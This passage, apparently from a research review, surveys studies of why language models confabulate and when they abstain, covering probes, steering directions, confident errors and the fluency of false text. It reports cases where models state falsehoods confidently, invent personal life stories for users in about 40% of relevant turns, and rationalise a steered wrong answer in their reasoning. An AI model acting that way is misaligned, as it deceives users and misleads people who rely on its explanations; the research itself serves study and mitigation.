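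Multiplying the commitment-promoting components by 1,000 almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but multiplying the abstention-promoting ones by 1,000 left wrong answers close to their original level in most models. Because the model rescales its vector before computing the logits, a component amplified this much outweighs everything else, so the test shows what that component does by itself. The researchers infer that the abstention-promoting components are corrective signals that cannot guarantee abstention on their own.

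The asymmetry may have a simpler explanation. Only 17 tokens count as abstaining and all the others count as answering, so scaling up almost any direction far enough would probably make an answering token the most likely. Amplifying random components by the same factors would show how much of the asymmetry comes from this imbalance. The results at small factors are less affected by this problem, and they show that a stronger push towards abstention can prevent some wrong answers but also causes more unnecessary abstentions.

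### A classifier that reads the circuit

The margin sums all the contributions, so one large value can hide a consistent pattern, as with layer 19 in the multiple sclerosis example. Nguyen and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network on the separate contributions of the circuit's components to decide whether the model should answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. A network trained on the same number of components from outside the circuit did no better than the margin. A linear classifier using the circuit reached 79.8%, so most of the gain comes from keeping the contributions separate.

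The headline result is that the classifier reduced unnecessary abstentions by a factor of 2.5. Its effect on wrong answers was smaller, and can be worked out from the accuracy and recall in the paper:

| Dataset | Unanswerable questions answered: margin | Classifier | Answerable questions declined: margin | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 35% | 8% | 24% | 7% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 42% | 39% | 25% | 12% |
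| MuSiQue | 12% | 26% | 47% | 19% |
| Average | 30% | 25% | 32% | 13% |

The classifier prevented most of the wrong answers on KUQ. On MuSiQue it more than doubled the number of wrong answers but greatly reduced unnecessary abstentions. It also transferred to two datasets it had not seen in training, where its accuracy averaged 6.9 points higher than the margin's.

The KUQ result may partly reflect how the questions are worded. Questions about unsolved problems and future events often sound different from trivia questions, and a classifier can pick up on that difference without detecting anything about what the model knows. The paper's comparisons don't include a classifier that reads only the question text.

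The study is also narrower than its title suggests. Its unanswerable questions either have no known answer or depend on a passage that doesn't contain the answer. It doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a false birthplace for a real but obscure person.

### Opening words and what follows them

Kazei designed ConfabQA, the set of 784 questions described at the start of this report, to cover such cases. The questions span science, history, culture and cinema and fall into three categories: 143 on well-known facts, 153 on obscure ones and 488 on events after the model's training data ended. Tests often combine easy older facts with recent events, so a probe can predict the model's errors just by detecting whether a question is about something recent. The obscure questions make this less effective because the model can get them wrong even though they are about older facts.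 One asks who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answer, Rod Steiger, was probably in the training text, but Qwen3-1.7B named someone else.

The question-only baselines mentioned earlier check for the same problem in another way. Kazei trained four: one on the words of the question, one on surface features such as its length and whether it mentioned a year, and two that added first the subject area and then the expected difficulty to those features. On recent events alone, the probe still beat the best baseline, with 87.0% accuracy against 77.4% in predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would decline or answer wrongly. The model's activity therefore contains information about whether it will abstain that simple features of the question don't supply.

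Kazei then looked for a direction that would cause abstention and found three. One came from the probe, one from a sparse autoencoder feature, and one from a direct search for the vector that most raised the probability of an abstaining first token. The directions are quite different, with angles of 50 to 81 degrees between them, but a strong enough push along any of them made Qwen3-1.7B open with words such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". The table shows the results for the probe's direction, with 30 questions in each group and the size of the push given relative to the length of the vector it changes.

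| Original reply | Push | Opened as an abstention | Full reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.9 towards abstaining | 97% | 30% abstained |
| Abstention | 1.2 away from abstaining | 0% | 77% wrong, 17% abstained |
| Correct | 1.2 away from abstaining | 0% | 93% correct |
| Correct | 1.8 towards abstaining | 100% | 53% correct, 33% wrong |

The model's opening words are largely separate from the knowledge behind its answer. When the push stopped the model from abstaining, it mostly gave wrong answers, so it usually hadn't known the answers it withheld. When the push made the model open by abstaining on questions it could answer, about half the replies still gave the right answer.

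Kazei also forced the reply to begin with the usual opening word, without changing the model's internal activity. Again, about a third of the wrong answers became abstentions. So the push seems to have worked by selecting the first token, and the model then continued as it normally would from that word. Gemma 2 2B was easier to influence. A very strong push turned 87% of its wrong answers into abstentions, and more moderate pushes turned 30–40%, compared with 3–20% for random directions of the same size.

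This matters for the commit-abstain margin, which also depends on the first token. In ordinary use the first token predicts the rest of the reply well, as the 97.6% agreement shows, but it may be a much poorer predictor after an intervention. The removal and amplification experiments recorded changes in the margin, so they don't establish that the full replies would have changed as often.

A response that opens like an abstention can go on to confabulate. When asked who was Treasury Secretary in the second Trump administration, Qwen3-1.7B replied that there was no Secretary of the Treasury as of January 2025. The main grading counted this false claim as an abstention. A second AI grader, which could search the web, classed 38 of the 147 abstentions as wrong answers. An automated check of 400 ConfabQA questions about recent events also flagged 22 for a wrong reference answer or a false premise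 and 43 as ambiguous.

### The gap between detecting and declining

Several experiments have found a wide gap between what a probe can read from a model and what the model does. In one from 2026, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% accuracy, but the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones. It also abstained on 27% of the answerable ones, so whether it abstained had almost nothing to do with whether the question had an answer. The gap may be smaller than it looks. The answerable questions came from existing trivia sets and the unanswerable ones from elsewhere, so the probe could have relied on differences in style. Many of the unanswerable questions were also hypothetical or matters of opinion, and a model can answer those without confabulating.

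*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a similar gap in medicine. A probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous from harmless clinical cases with an AUROC of 0.982, while the model's written replies flagged 45.1% of the hazards. The paper calls this a 53-percentage-point gap, but subtracting a detection rate from an AUROC isn't meaningful because they measure different things. A fair comparison would set the probe's threshold so that it raised as many false alarms as the model, then count the hazards each one caught.

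The gap also appears when a model writes out its reasoning. According to *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), reasoning models may notice that a question lacks necessary information and then give a definite answer anyway. Reinforcement learning made them better at both noticing and abstaining, but the gap remained. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) reports the same gap in models that answer questions about images.

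Galeone and colleagues offer a geometric explanation, based mostly on Gemma 2 2B. They asked the model about real and invented things, with questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the real things from the invented ones perfectly (AUROC 1.000), but the model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

The team compared a direction that detects invented entities with one that produces refusals. To build the refusal direction, they averaged the model's output weights for tokens such as "No" and "cannot" and subtracted the average for tokens such as "The" and "Yes". The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, which means they were about 83 degrees apart, or nearly perpendicular. On questions about invented entities, the detection direction lowered the logits of refusal tokens and raised that of "The", the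 usual opening of a made-up answer. It therefore made a false answer slightly more likely.

The team built two "detection directions", one from the model's activity and one from its output weights, and they were almost at right angles to each other. Adding the first reduced refusals, but adding the second cut made-up answers from about 70% to 40%, so control along a detection direction partly worked.

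Rotating the second version by 15 degrees towards the refusal direction gave better results on a harder set of questions. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, such as the "Treaty of Valmora". The model lost only one correct answer on 55 questions about real things. It isn't clear how much the rotation contributed. In an earlier trial with 20 invented entities, the unrotated direction produced refusals 85% of the time and the rotated one 90%, a difference of one question.

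Other researchers had more success steering with a direction that detects unanswerable questions. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, gave models maths and code problems with no valid answer, such as finding the cotangent of −540 degrees. In 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, one direction separated possible from impossible problems with an average AUROC of 0.939. It was nearly at right angles to the direction for refusing harmful requests, with an average cosine of 0.087. The two directions were already far apart in the base models they checked, so later training didn't create the gap between them.

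Du and Hu then steered four of the models. In Mistral 7B, adding the direction made the model treat more valid problems as invalid, and subtracting it made the model accept more impossible ones. For both maths and code, the effect was 33 to 44 percentage points larger than with a random direction. Results in the other three models were mixed, and neither adding nor subtracting the direction worked for Qwen3-14B on maths problems. The replies rarely contained standard refusal phrases, which suggests that recognising an impossible problem and saying "I can't answer" are partly separate behaviours.

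Two directions with a small cosine may still have related effects. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) extracted separate directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests in Qwen3-4B. They used pairs of questions that differed only in the relevant detail, such as whether a novel was real or fictional. Adding the directions in the middle layers raised abstention for all three causes and subtracting them lowered it, except that abstention on harmful requests could not rise because the model already refused all of them.

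The cosine between the directions for missing knowledge and harmful requests was only 0.19, yet steering with one affected the other. When asked who played a fictional character in a real film, Qwen3-4B first reasoned that it didn't recall her. After Galeone and colleagues subtracted the harmful-request direction, the model named an actress who doesn't exist. They conclude that the cosine can't predict how easily a behaviour can be steered. The low cosine shows that detection and refusal are different directions, but it doesn't explain why a particular model answers.

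There may also be no single signal for "unanswerable". *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested six open models and found that a signal transfers well between datasets whose questions are unanswerable for the same reason. A question may leave out a necessary detail, come with a passage that lacks the answer, or ask about something nobody knows. A model could respond properly to one of these kinds of question and miss the others.

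### Declining by default and answering by default

Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer unless something suppresses its "can't answer" features. Kazei argues that Qwen3-1.7B does the opposite and answers by default unless something, usually a recent date, makes it abstain. He searched 32,768 sparse autoencoder features and found a group associated with abstention but none that marked confabulation in general. The features most typical of wrong answers reflected the topic or phrasing of the question. On this view, the model confabulates when its normal answering process runs without the fact it needs.

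The search could have missed a feature for confabulation, because the sparse autoencoder came from the base version of the model and captured only about half of the variation in the chat model's activity. The feature that promotes the opening word "As" was active on every abstention and on 49% of the wrong answers. In that 49%, part of the machinery for abstaining was active, but the model answered anyway.

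The behaviour of small models varies widely. The table shows how often they declined when they had no correct answer to give.

| Model | Questions | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Invented entities | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Recent events | 97.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Passages without the answer (SQuAD 2.0) | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Invented entities | 40% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Recent events | 37% |
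| Qwen3-1.7B | Obscure older facts | 0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Invented entities | About 30% |

Llama models look far more cautious than Qwen models on questions about recent events or invented things. However, Llama 3.2 3B declined almost every question about recent events that it couldn't answer, but only half of the questions about a passage that lacked the answer. Gemma 2 2B is also hard to classify. Kazei groups it with the models that decline by default, based on the entity features that Ferrando and colleagues found, yet it made up most of its answers about invented entities. A model's default therefore seems to depend on the kind of question, and a refusal rate alone doesn't show the mechanism behind it.

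The alignment between the detection and refusal directions doesn't explain these differences either. Their cosine was 0.20 in Llama 3.2 1B, which declined every question about an invented entity, and 0.12 in Gemma 2 2B, which declined few. Galeone and colleagues infer that Llama's refusals must depend on some route that these directions don't capture.

Kazei suggests that post-training sets the default, which would fit with how Llama 3 was trained to refuse questions it consistently got wrong. Model size probably doesn't explain the differences in his tests, because the three models he compared all have between 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. To isolate the effect of post-training, researchers would have to post-train the same base model twice, once with the refusal stage and once without, and compare how often each version abstains.

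## False answers about familiar subjects

Most of the false answers described so far concern people or facts that a model knows little about, and the model's internal activity often contains some sign of this limited knowledge. Errors about well-known subjects can lack such a sign. Cheang and colleagues argue that models produce many of these errors through the same three steps as correct recall (enrichment, transfer and extraction).

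The researchers' main example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. A model may answer "Chicago" when it completes both "Barack Obama studied in the city of" and "Barack Obama was born in the city of". The second answer is wrong because he was born in Honolulu. The researchers count the first as correct, but it is also wrong, because Obama taught law in Chicago and studied elsewhere. Their argument still holds if "studied" is changed to "taught law", because a strong association can supply the right answer to one question and the wrong answer to another. An obscure name such as Brenda Johnston has no strong associations, so a model that says she was born in Portland is guessing from the rest of the sentence.

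### Sorting errors by how much they depend on the subject

The researchers tested this idea on 12,293 prompts about people, built from Wikidata. Each prompt asks for a father, mother, spouse or birth date, and most begin with wording like "The name of the father of". Two base models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, completed each prompt with their most probable answer.

To sort the wrong answers, the researchers blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the probabilities of the next token changed. If *P* is the distribution before blocking and *Q* the distribution after it, the change is

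*JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)*

where *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, and KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution departs from another. The result, called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if blocking the name changes nothing and ln 2 (about 0.69) if *P* and *Q* have no tokens in common. The cut-off was the average divergence for correct answers. The paper calls errors above it "associated hallucinations", because they depend heavily on the subject, and the rest "unassociated hallucinations".

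| Answers | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

By this test, 16% of Llama's errors and 14% of Mistral's were associated. These figures are probably too low. The cut-off is an average, so some correct answers must also fall below it, and some "unassociated" errors depend on the subject as much as those correct answers do.

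Associated errors mostly involve famous people. The researchers divided the subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. In the least-viewed group, Llama answered 5% of prompts correctly and made associated errors on 1% and unassociated errors on 94%. In the most-viewed group, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated errors therefore rose from about 1% of all errors to 29%, though unassociated errors were still more than twice as common. Users probably ask about famous people more often than obscure ones, so associated errors may make up a larger share of the errors they see than the overall count suggests.

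### Why these errors are hard to detect

Inside Llama, associated errors looked much like correct answers. The vectors at the person's name were about as long in both cases, whereas for unassociated errors they were about 5% shorter in the middle layers. Attention also carried about as much information from the name to the last position for associated errors as for correct answers. When the researchers corrupted the model's activity at different layers and positions, the same places mattered for both.

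This information changed the vectors at the last position. In early layers, the vectors were nearly alike for all prompts, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9 within each group. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, because each vector now held details about a particular person. It was still about 0.5 among unassociated errors, whose vectors held little information about the person and mostly reflected the wording that the prompts shared. The unassociated errors therefore formed a separate cluster, while associated errors were mixed in with the correct answers.

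The researchers then tried several ways of detecting each kind of error. They trained each probe on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers and tested it on 200 of each. The table gives the AUROC for Llama.

| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Vector at the last position | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Vectors at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
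| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The answer's probability was no better than chance at detecting associated errors. The best probe did somewhat better, so the model's activity contains some information about which of these answers are wrong. But at a threshold of 0.5, it caught only 60% of associated errors and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers. For unassociated errors, it caught 87% and wrongly flagged less than 8% of correct answers.

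Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling stored information rather than whether its answer is true. A probe that seems to detect falsehood may therefore be detecting a lack of recall. Such a probe would work well on questions about obscure people but poorly on questions about celebrities.

### Training the model to refuse

The same difference appeared when the researchers tried to teach Llama to abstain. They fine-tuned one copy on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 unassociated errors, replacing each wrong answer with one of ten stock refusals. They trained another copy the same way on associated errors.

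| Training errors | Refused: unassociated | Refused: associated |
|---|---|---|
| Unassociated | 82% | 28% |
| Associated | 23.5% | 33% |

The copy trained on unassociated errors learned to refuse new prompts of the same kind. It also refused 29.5% of the prompts that the original model answered correctly and 28% of those that led to associated errors, so it had not learned to distinguish associated errors from correct answers.

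Training directly on associated errors hardly helped. The researchers argue that refusal training generalises only if the examples share an internal pattern that the model can link to refusing. Unassociated errors share the pattern produced by a prompt with little information about its subject. The vectors for associated errors differ from person to person and overlap with those for correct answers, so the model can learn to refuse individual examples without learning a rule that applies to new ones. The training also made only one pass through 2,000 examples and adjusted only a small set of added weights, so a longer run might have done better.

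### Does the sorting explain the result?

The groups differ partly because of how the researchers formed them. They selected associated errors that depended strongly on attention to the name, so a strong flow of information from the name was expected. The researchers acknowledge this and treat the experiments that corrupted the name's vectors as independent confirmation. Those experiments are only partly independent, because the name's vectors can affect the last position only through attention.

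Selecting errors where blocking the subject greatly changes the model's probabilities probably also favours confident errors. Blocking the subject can change the probabilities a great deal when the model puts most of its probability on one name, but may change them little when it spreads that probability over hundreds of common first names. This selection would make the answer's probability a poor detector of the chosen errors, whatever process produced them. A fairer test would measure whether a probe can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones when the model gave both with equal confidence.

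The tests are also narrow. Both models are small, and the prompts are sentences to complete, covering only four kinds of fact. The Obama example, which asks for a city, fits none of these. Because the main tests used base models, they don't show whether an assistant's known-entity features are active during associated errors. If they are, that would naturally link these errors to Claude's false answer about Karpathy, whose name is also closely tied to the field of the paper Claude named.

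Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) avoid the attention-based sorting in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer, and trained small models on descriptions of some of them. With probability *ρ*, a person's attribute was the one assigned to their surname, and otherwise it was random. They varied *ρ* and kept everything else the same.

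Some detectors, including probes and measures based on the model's output probabilities, worked well when *ρ* was 0, but most did poorly when it was 0.9. The same happened when the team trained an existing model, SmolLM2-1.7B, on the invented people. Teaching models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well as *ρ* rose, and models with a billion parameters did no better than those with 100 million.

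This is strong evidence that an association can cause confident errors, because the researchers controlled the association. But the cause differs from the one in the Obama example. Here the model has learned nothing about an unseen person except what the surname suggests. At a *ρ* of 0.9, a guess based on the surname is right at least nine times in ten, so high confidence is reasonable. The model has no information about which people are the exceptions, so no detector could find them by examining the model alone.

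Wang and colleagues also looked for the effect in larger models with the SimpleQA questions. To measure how strongly the things named in a question are associated with those in the model's answer, they took the Wikipedia articles that mention either and calculated the share that mention both. As this share rose, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 rated their answers as more certain and repeated them more consistently. In GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, every detector did worse as the share rose, and most were barely better than chance on the most strongly associated fifth of the questions. These results are only correlations, but they suggest that the problem isn't limited to small models or sentence completion.

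### Certain and wrong despite knowing the answer

A model may give a false answer about a familiar subject because it never learned the right one. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) ruled out that explanation in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* by studying only questions that a model could answer. They tested base and assistant versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on two sets of general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

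The researchers counted a question as known if the model answered it correctly all six times, once with its most probable answer and five times with random sampling. They then asked each known question again after a new introduction. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob are taking a test, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes. About 2–20% of the answers were now wrong, depending on the model, questions and introduction.

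The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers counted as certain. The researchers call these errors CHOKE, for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence". The table shows four of the paper's examples, all from the version with the child.

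| Model | Question | First answer | New answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral assistant | Who published the third *Harry Potter* book? | Scholastic | J.K. Rowling | 0.99 |
| Llama assistant | What gas does concentrated hydrochloric acid give off? | Hydrogen chloride | Hydrogen gas | 0.98 |
| Gemma assistant | Who played the mom on *Lost in Space*? | June Lockhart | Molly Parker | 0.89 |
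| Gemma base | What is the measure of the number of different species in an area? | Biodiversity | Species richness | 0.31 |

The first example resembles an associated error, since Rowling's name is more closely tied to the book than its publisher's is. The last two may not be errors. Molly Parker played the mother in the 2018 remake, and "species richness" is the standard term for the number of species in an area. The researchers removed many doubtful cases, such as synonyms, but comparing answers with a single reference can still count a correct answer as wrong. The true share of confident errors may therefore be lower than reported.

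The new introduction may not be the only reason the answers changed, because the test of knowledge gave the model three worked examples and the later test gave it one. The threshold also guarantees part of the result. Unless a measure of certainty separates right and wrong answers perfectly, some errors will fall on the wrong side of any threshold, and methods that rely on certainty will miss them.

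Confident errors tend to recur on the same questions. For the Mistral assistant on TriviaQA, 36% of the questions that produced a confident error under either introduction did so under both. The overlap was 8% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size, so the confident errors are not just noise in the measure of certainty. Fine-tuning also seems to increase the model's confidence in its errors. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the assistant's had a probability of at least 0.9.

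Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) addressed some of these doubts in their follow-up, *HACK*, which used more realistic introductions, including some that told the model to be accurate. After an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", Llama changed its answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Across all the introductions, models got 3–14% of known questions wrong. With the realistic ones, 9–43% of the errors were confident. For the base Mistral model, with certainty measured by probability, these rates imply that it made confident errors on roughly 1% of the TriviaQA questions it knew and 4% of the Natural Questions ones.

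The researchers checked that the models had learned the answers by steering their activity from the average for wrong answers towards the average for right ones. Steering can't supply a fact that a model never learned, so it should help mainly with facts the model has learned. It corrected 13–21% of errors on known questions and 5–7% of errors on questions the model had consistently failed. This supports the distinction between the two groups, although steering left most errors in both uncorrected.

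Probes also handled the confident errors better than certainty-based methods did, and training the probes on more of these errors improved them further. This seems to conflict with the poor results for associated errors. The reason may be that a model that has learned the right answer retains some trace of it while giving a wrong one. There would be no such trace if the model had never learned the answer. Sorting the same set of errors by both methods would test this.

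### How much the model knows when it is wrong

Two later studies examine how often models give wrong answers despite having knowledge of the right ones. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) measured the total probability a model gives to all the tokens that could begin the right answer. In nine Qwen and Llama assistants, this total was at least 0.2 for 16–47% of wrong answers, and this share was higher in larger models.

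These figures overstate how often the model had the answer. In about 80% of these cases, the model chose a token that could begin the right answer, but then continued differently. It might write "Adam Levine" when the answer was Adam Smith, and the probability of "Adam" is weak evidence that it had the right answer. The evidence is clearer when the model chose some other first token. In one example, the answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. "Saint", "St" and "C" shared about half of the probability, but the most probable token was "Mos", with 31%, so the model began a different answer. Cases like this made up 3% of all errors in the smallest models and 10% in Llama 3.1 70B.

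In these clearer cases, larger assistant models gave the wrong first token a higher probability, which rose from 0.31 to 0.57 in the Qwen models. In base models of the same sizes, it stayed at about 0.30. Yeom and colleagues infer that fine-tuning makes a model put more probability on its preferred answer, whether right or wrong. This fits the difference between the two Mistral models.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the passage leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer four questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. For example, a model may correctly say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to name the band that played its first gig there.

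GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but couldn't recall 25–33% of them without writing out their reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly. The study used a strict standard, requiring success on all four questions, and didn't measure certainty. Still, it shows that a wrong answer to one wording of a question is poor evidence that a model never learned the fact, especially for the largest models.

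### Limits of looking for low confidence

Many methods for preventing confabulation make the model abstain when its confidence is low. They measure confidence by the probability of the answer, the agreement among several answers or the output of a probe. These methods work best when the model has little information and spreads its probability over many answers. They miss errors in which a strong association or a particular wording gives one wrong answer most of the probability. Raising the confidence threshold would catch more of these errors but also withhold more correct answers.

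Semantic entropy is designed to detect only arbitrary errors, so it can't catch an error that the model repeats. The two-answer safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested can't catch one either.

Adding a model's internal activity to other signals may improve error detection only a little. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a detector from everything they could measure in the prompt and output, including the answer's text and probabilities, then added the model's internal activity. This raised the AUROC by about 0.004 on a task that asked for cybersecurity identifiers, where the first detector was already close to perfect. On multiple-choice questions, which left more room to improve, the gain was about 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B in the strictest comparison. The study didn't separate confident errors from others, so the gain for confident errors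 could be larger or smaller.

The two kinds of confident error also call for different checks. If the model can give the right answer under another wording, rephrasing the question may expose the error. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, the wrong answers under the two introductions overlapped by only 30–50%, so many of them changed with the wording. If the model has learned only the misleading association, it may well give the same answer under other wordings, and correcting it requires information from outside the model. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *Delusions of Large Language Models* that high-confidence errors are harder than others to correct by fine-tuning the model or asking it to reconsider. One remedy they explored was letting the model look up documents before it answers.

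## Why false text reads as smoothly as true text

Readers can't see a model's internal activity, so they have to judge an answer by its wording, which is a poor guide because false answers are usually as fluent as true ones. Sui and colleagues argue that false text is actually more coherent than true text. They define confabulation as an impulse to turn the available information into a self-consistent story, even when there is too little information, and they think this impulse has some value.

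### Do false replies tell more of a story?

To look for this impulse, the researchers measured "narrativity", or how closely a text resembles a story. They trained a classifier based on the model ELECTRA-large on Reddit texts that experts had labelled as stories or non-stories. A text's narrativity is the probability the classifier gives to "story". They then scored replies from three collections of conversations, where each reply was already labelled as hallucinated or not.

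| Collection | Mean narrativity: hallucinated | Partly hallucinated | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.620 | 0.606 | 0.518 |
| HaluEval | 0.655 | – | 0.638 |
| BEGIN | 0.658 | 0.612 | 0.561 |

On average, hallucinated replies were the most story-like in all three datasets. They scored about half a standard deviation higher than true replies in FaithDial and BEGIN, but only about a tenth of a standard deviation higher in HaluEval. The HaluEval medians are almost equal (0.669 for hallucinated replies and 0.664 for true ones), and at the 75th percentile true replies score slightly higher (0.768 versus 0.759).

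The researchers also used logistic regression to predict the hallucination label from narrativity:

*log-odds of the label = 0.368 + 0.631 × narrativity*

By this formula, a reply with a narrativity of 0.5 has a 66% chance of carrying the label, and one with a narrativity of 0.7 has a 69% chance. With 43,842 replies, the relationship is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it barely helps predict whether a particular reply is false.

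The coherence scores came from DEAM, a metric based on a model that learned to recognise conversations whose meaning had been deliberately disrupted. More story-like replies scored as more coherent. The coefficient was 0.372. On the usual scale for this type of regression, raising narrativity by 0.1 therefore raises predicted coherence by less than 0.01. The pseudo R², a measure of fit that is near 0 when a predictor explains almost nothing, was 0.004.

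This analysis relates coherence to storytelling, not to falsehood. Sui and colleagues state in their abstract that hallucinated outputs are more coherent than true ones, but the paper never directly compares the two and has no appendix. The claim doesn't follow from the two correlations, because false replies could be more story-like, and story-like replies more coherent, while false replies were still less coherent overall. The researchers decline to claim that narrativity causes coherence, and they call for human evaluations.

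### Where the replies came from

The three collections contain little evidence about how current models confabulate. People wrote the original replies in FaithDial, and BEGIN combines human replies with the output of GPT-2 and two other early systems. FaithDial's "true" group also includes replies that annotators called generic or uncooperative, which are probably less narrative whether or not they are true.

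Researchers had ChatGPT write the false replies in HaluEval. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, argues that such text carries traces of the instruction, so a measurement may detect those traces instead of the falsehood. Marín therefore had a non-expert answer questions from memory, and paired 212 of the false answers with correct ones of similar length. Asked about a type of US retirement account, the person invented a 15% withdrawal tax but used the vocabulary of real tax guidance. Asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 works, the person described the correction of protein folding.

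Marín compared answers using sentence encoders, which turn texts into vectors that lie close together when the texts have similar wording and subject matter. The CRISPR error is easier to detect this way because it uses terms from a neighbouring field. The tax error is harder to detect. Marín's working hypothesis is that an answer of "Sydney" instead of "Canberra" for Australia's capital should be practically impossible to detect, since both names fit the question equally well.

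No published study appears to have compared the coherence of true and false replies that current assistants wrote in ordinary use. It is much safer to claim that false text can be fully coherent than that it is more coherent than true text. Some tests rely on the first claim. Under one grading prompt, reproduced in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), an AI judge must rate coherence without considering accuracy, and an entirely incorrect answer can score 100 out of 100.

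### Is confabulation ever useful?

Sui and colleagues defend confabulation on the grounds that people rely on stories to persuade others, make sense of events and recover from trauma. A model that fills gaps with a story shares this tendency, and they worry that eliminating confabulation would also remove abilities central to communication. They suggest that confabulation could help with creative writing, legal analogies and the discovery of new proteins.

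The main objection is that these benefits usually depend on the reader knowing that the story may be invented. The researchers cite evidence that stories persuade people better than structured arguments, particularly in healthcare. If so, a false medical answer told as a story is more dangerous than a clumsy one. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) notes that older models often produced obvious nonsense, so their errors were easier to spot. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) points out that readers also tend to assume fluent text has meaning and intent behind it.

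A model can also invent facts about itself. In *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026), when users described a personal experience and invited a reasoning model to respond in kind, the model made up a life story on about 40% of these turns. This may build rapport, but only by deceiving someone who is describing real events. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people benefit more from story-like confabulations than from plainer facts.

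Three of the four researchers later defended a narrower version of the idea in *Critical Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2025). They built timelines for 156 little-known people from an archive of Black writing and thought, removed one event from a timeline and asked models to fill the gap. An answer counted as correct if it was close enough in meaning to the real event. GPT-5 did best, scoring 59.7% with its best prompt. In this task the gap is marked, historical evidence limits the possible answers, and the scoring rewards closeness to the truth. This supports using models to make informed guesses, provided that everyone treats the results as guesses, but it doesn't justify false answers presented as fact.

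### Why fluency carries little information about truth

Pretraining rewards plausible continuations, as explained earlier, and its objective contains no separate term for truth:

*loss = −(sum of log P(next token | previous tokens))*

True and false statements about a subject share most of their grammar and vocabulary, so a model that learns to write one kind also learns to write the other. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) call the result "fluency without a truth term" in *From Architecture to Output*.

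Inventing a detail is also easier than getting it right, because an invented detail only has to fit the surrounding text. A model that hasn't learned where a scientist was born can generate a likely city, then a nearby university, then a career that fits both. The resulting biography may be more consistent than one that left gaps where the model lacked information.

Once an answer is settled, the model may also fit the supporting text to it. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers steered Qwen 2.5 1.5B towards "Yes" on a puzzle it had correctly answered "No". In the puzzle, Mya finished below Ada in a golf tournament and Mel finished above her, so Ada can't have won. The steered model wrote that Mel finishing above Ada "means Ada finished above Mel", and concluded that Ada won. That conclusion follows from what the model wrote, so a reader who checked only the logic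 of the last step would find nothing wrong.

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, looked for the internal basis of this kind of consistency in 22 open models. He put a "Yes" or "No" into the conversation as the model's own answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and then asked another question about chess. He measured the influence of the first answer as

*coupling = log-odds of "Yes" after a first "Yes" − log-odds of "Yes" after a first "No"*

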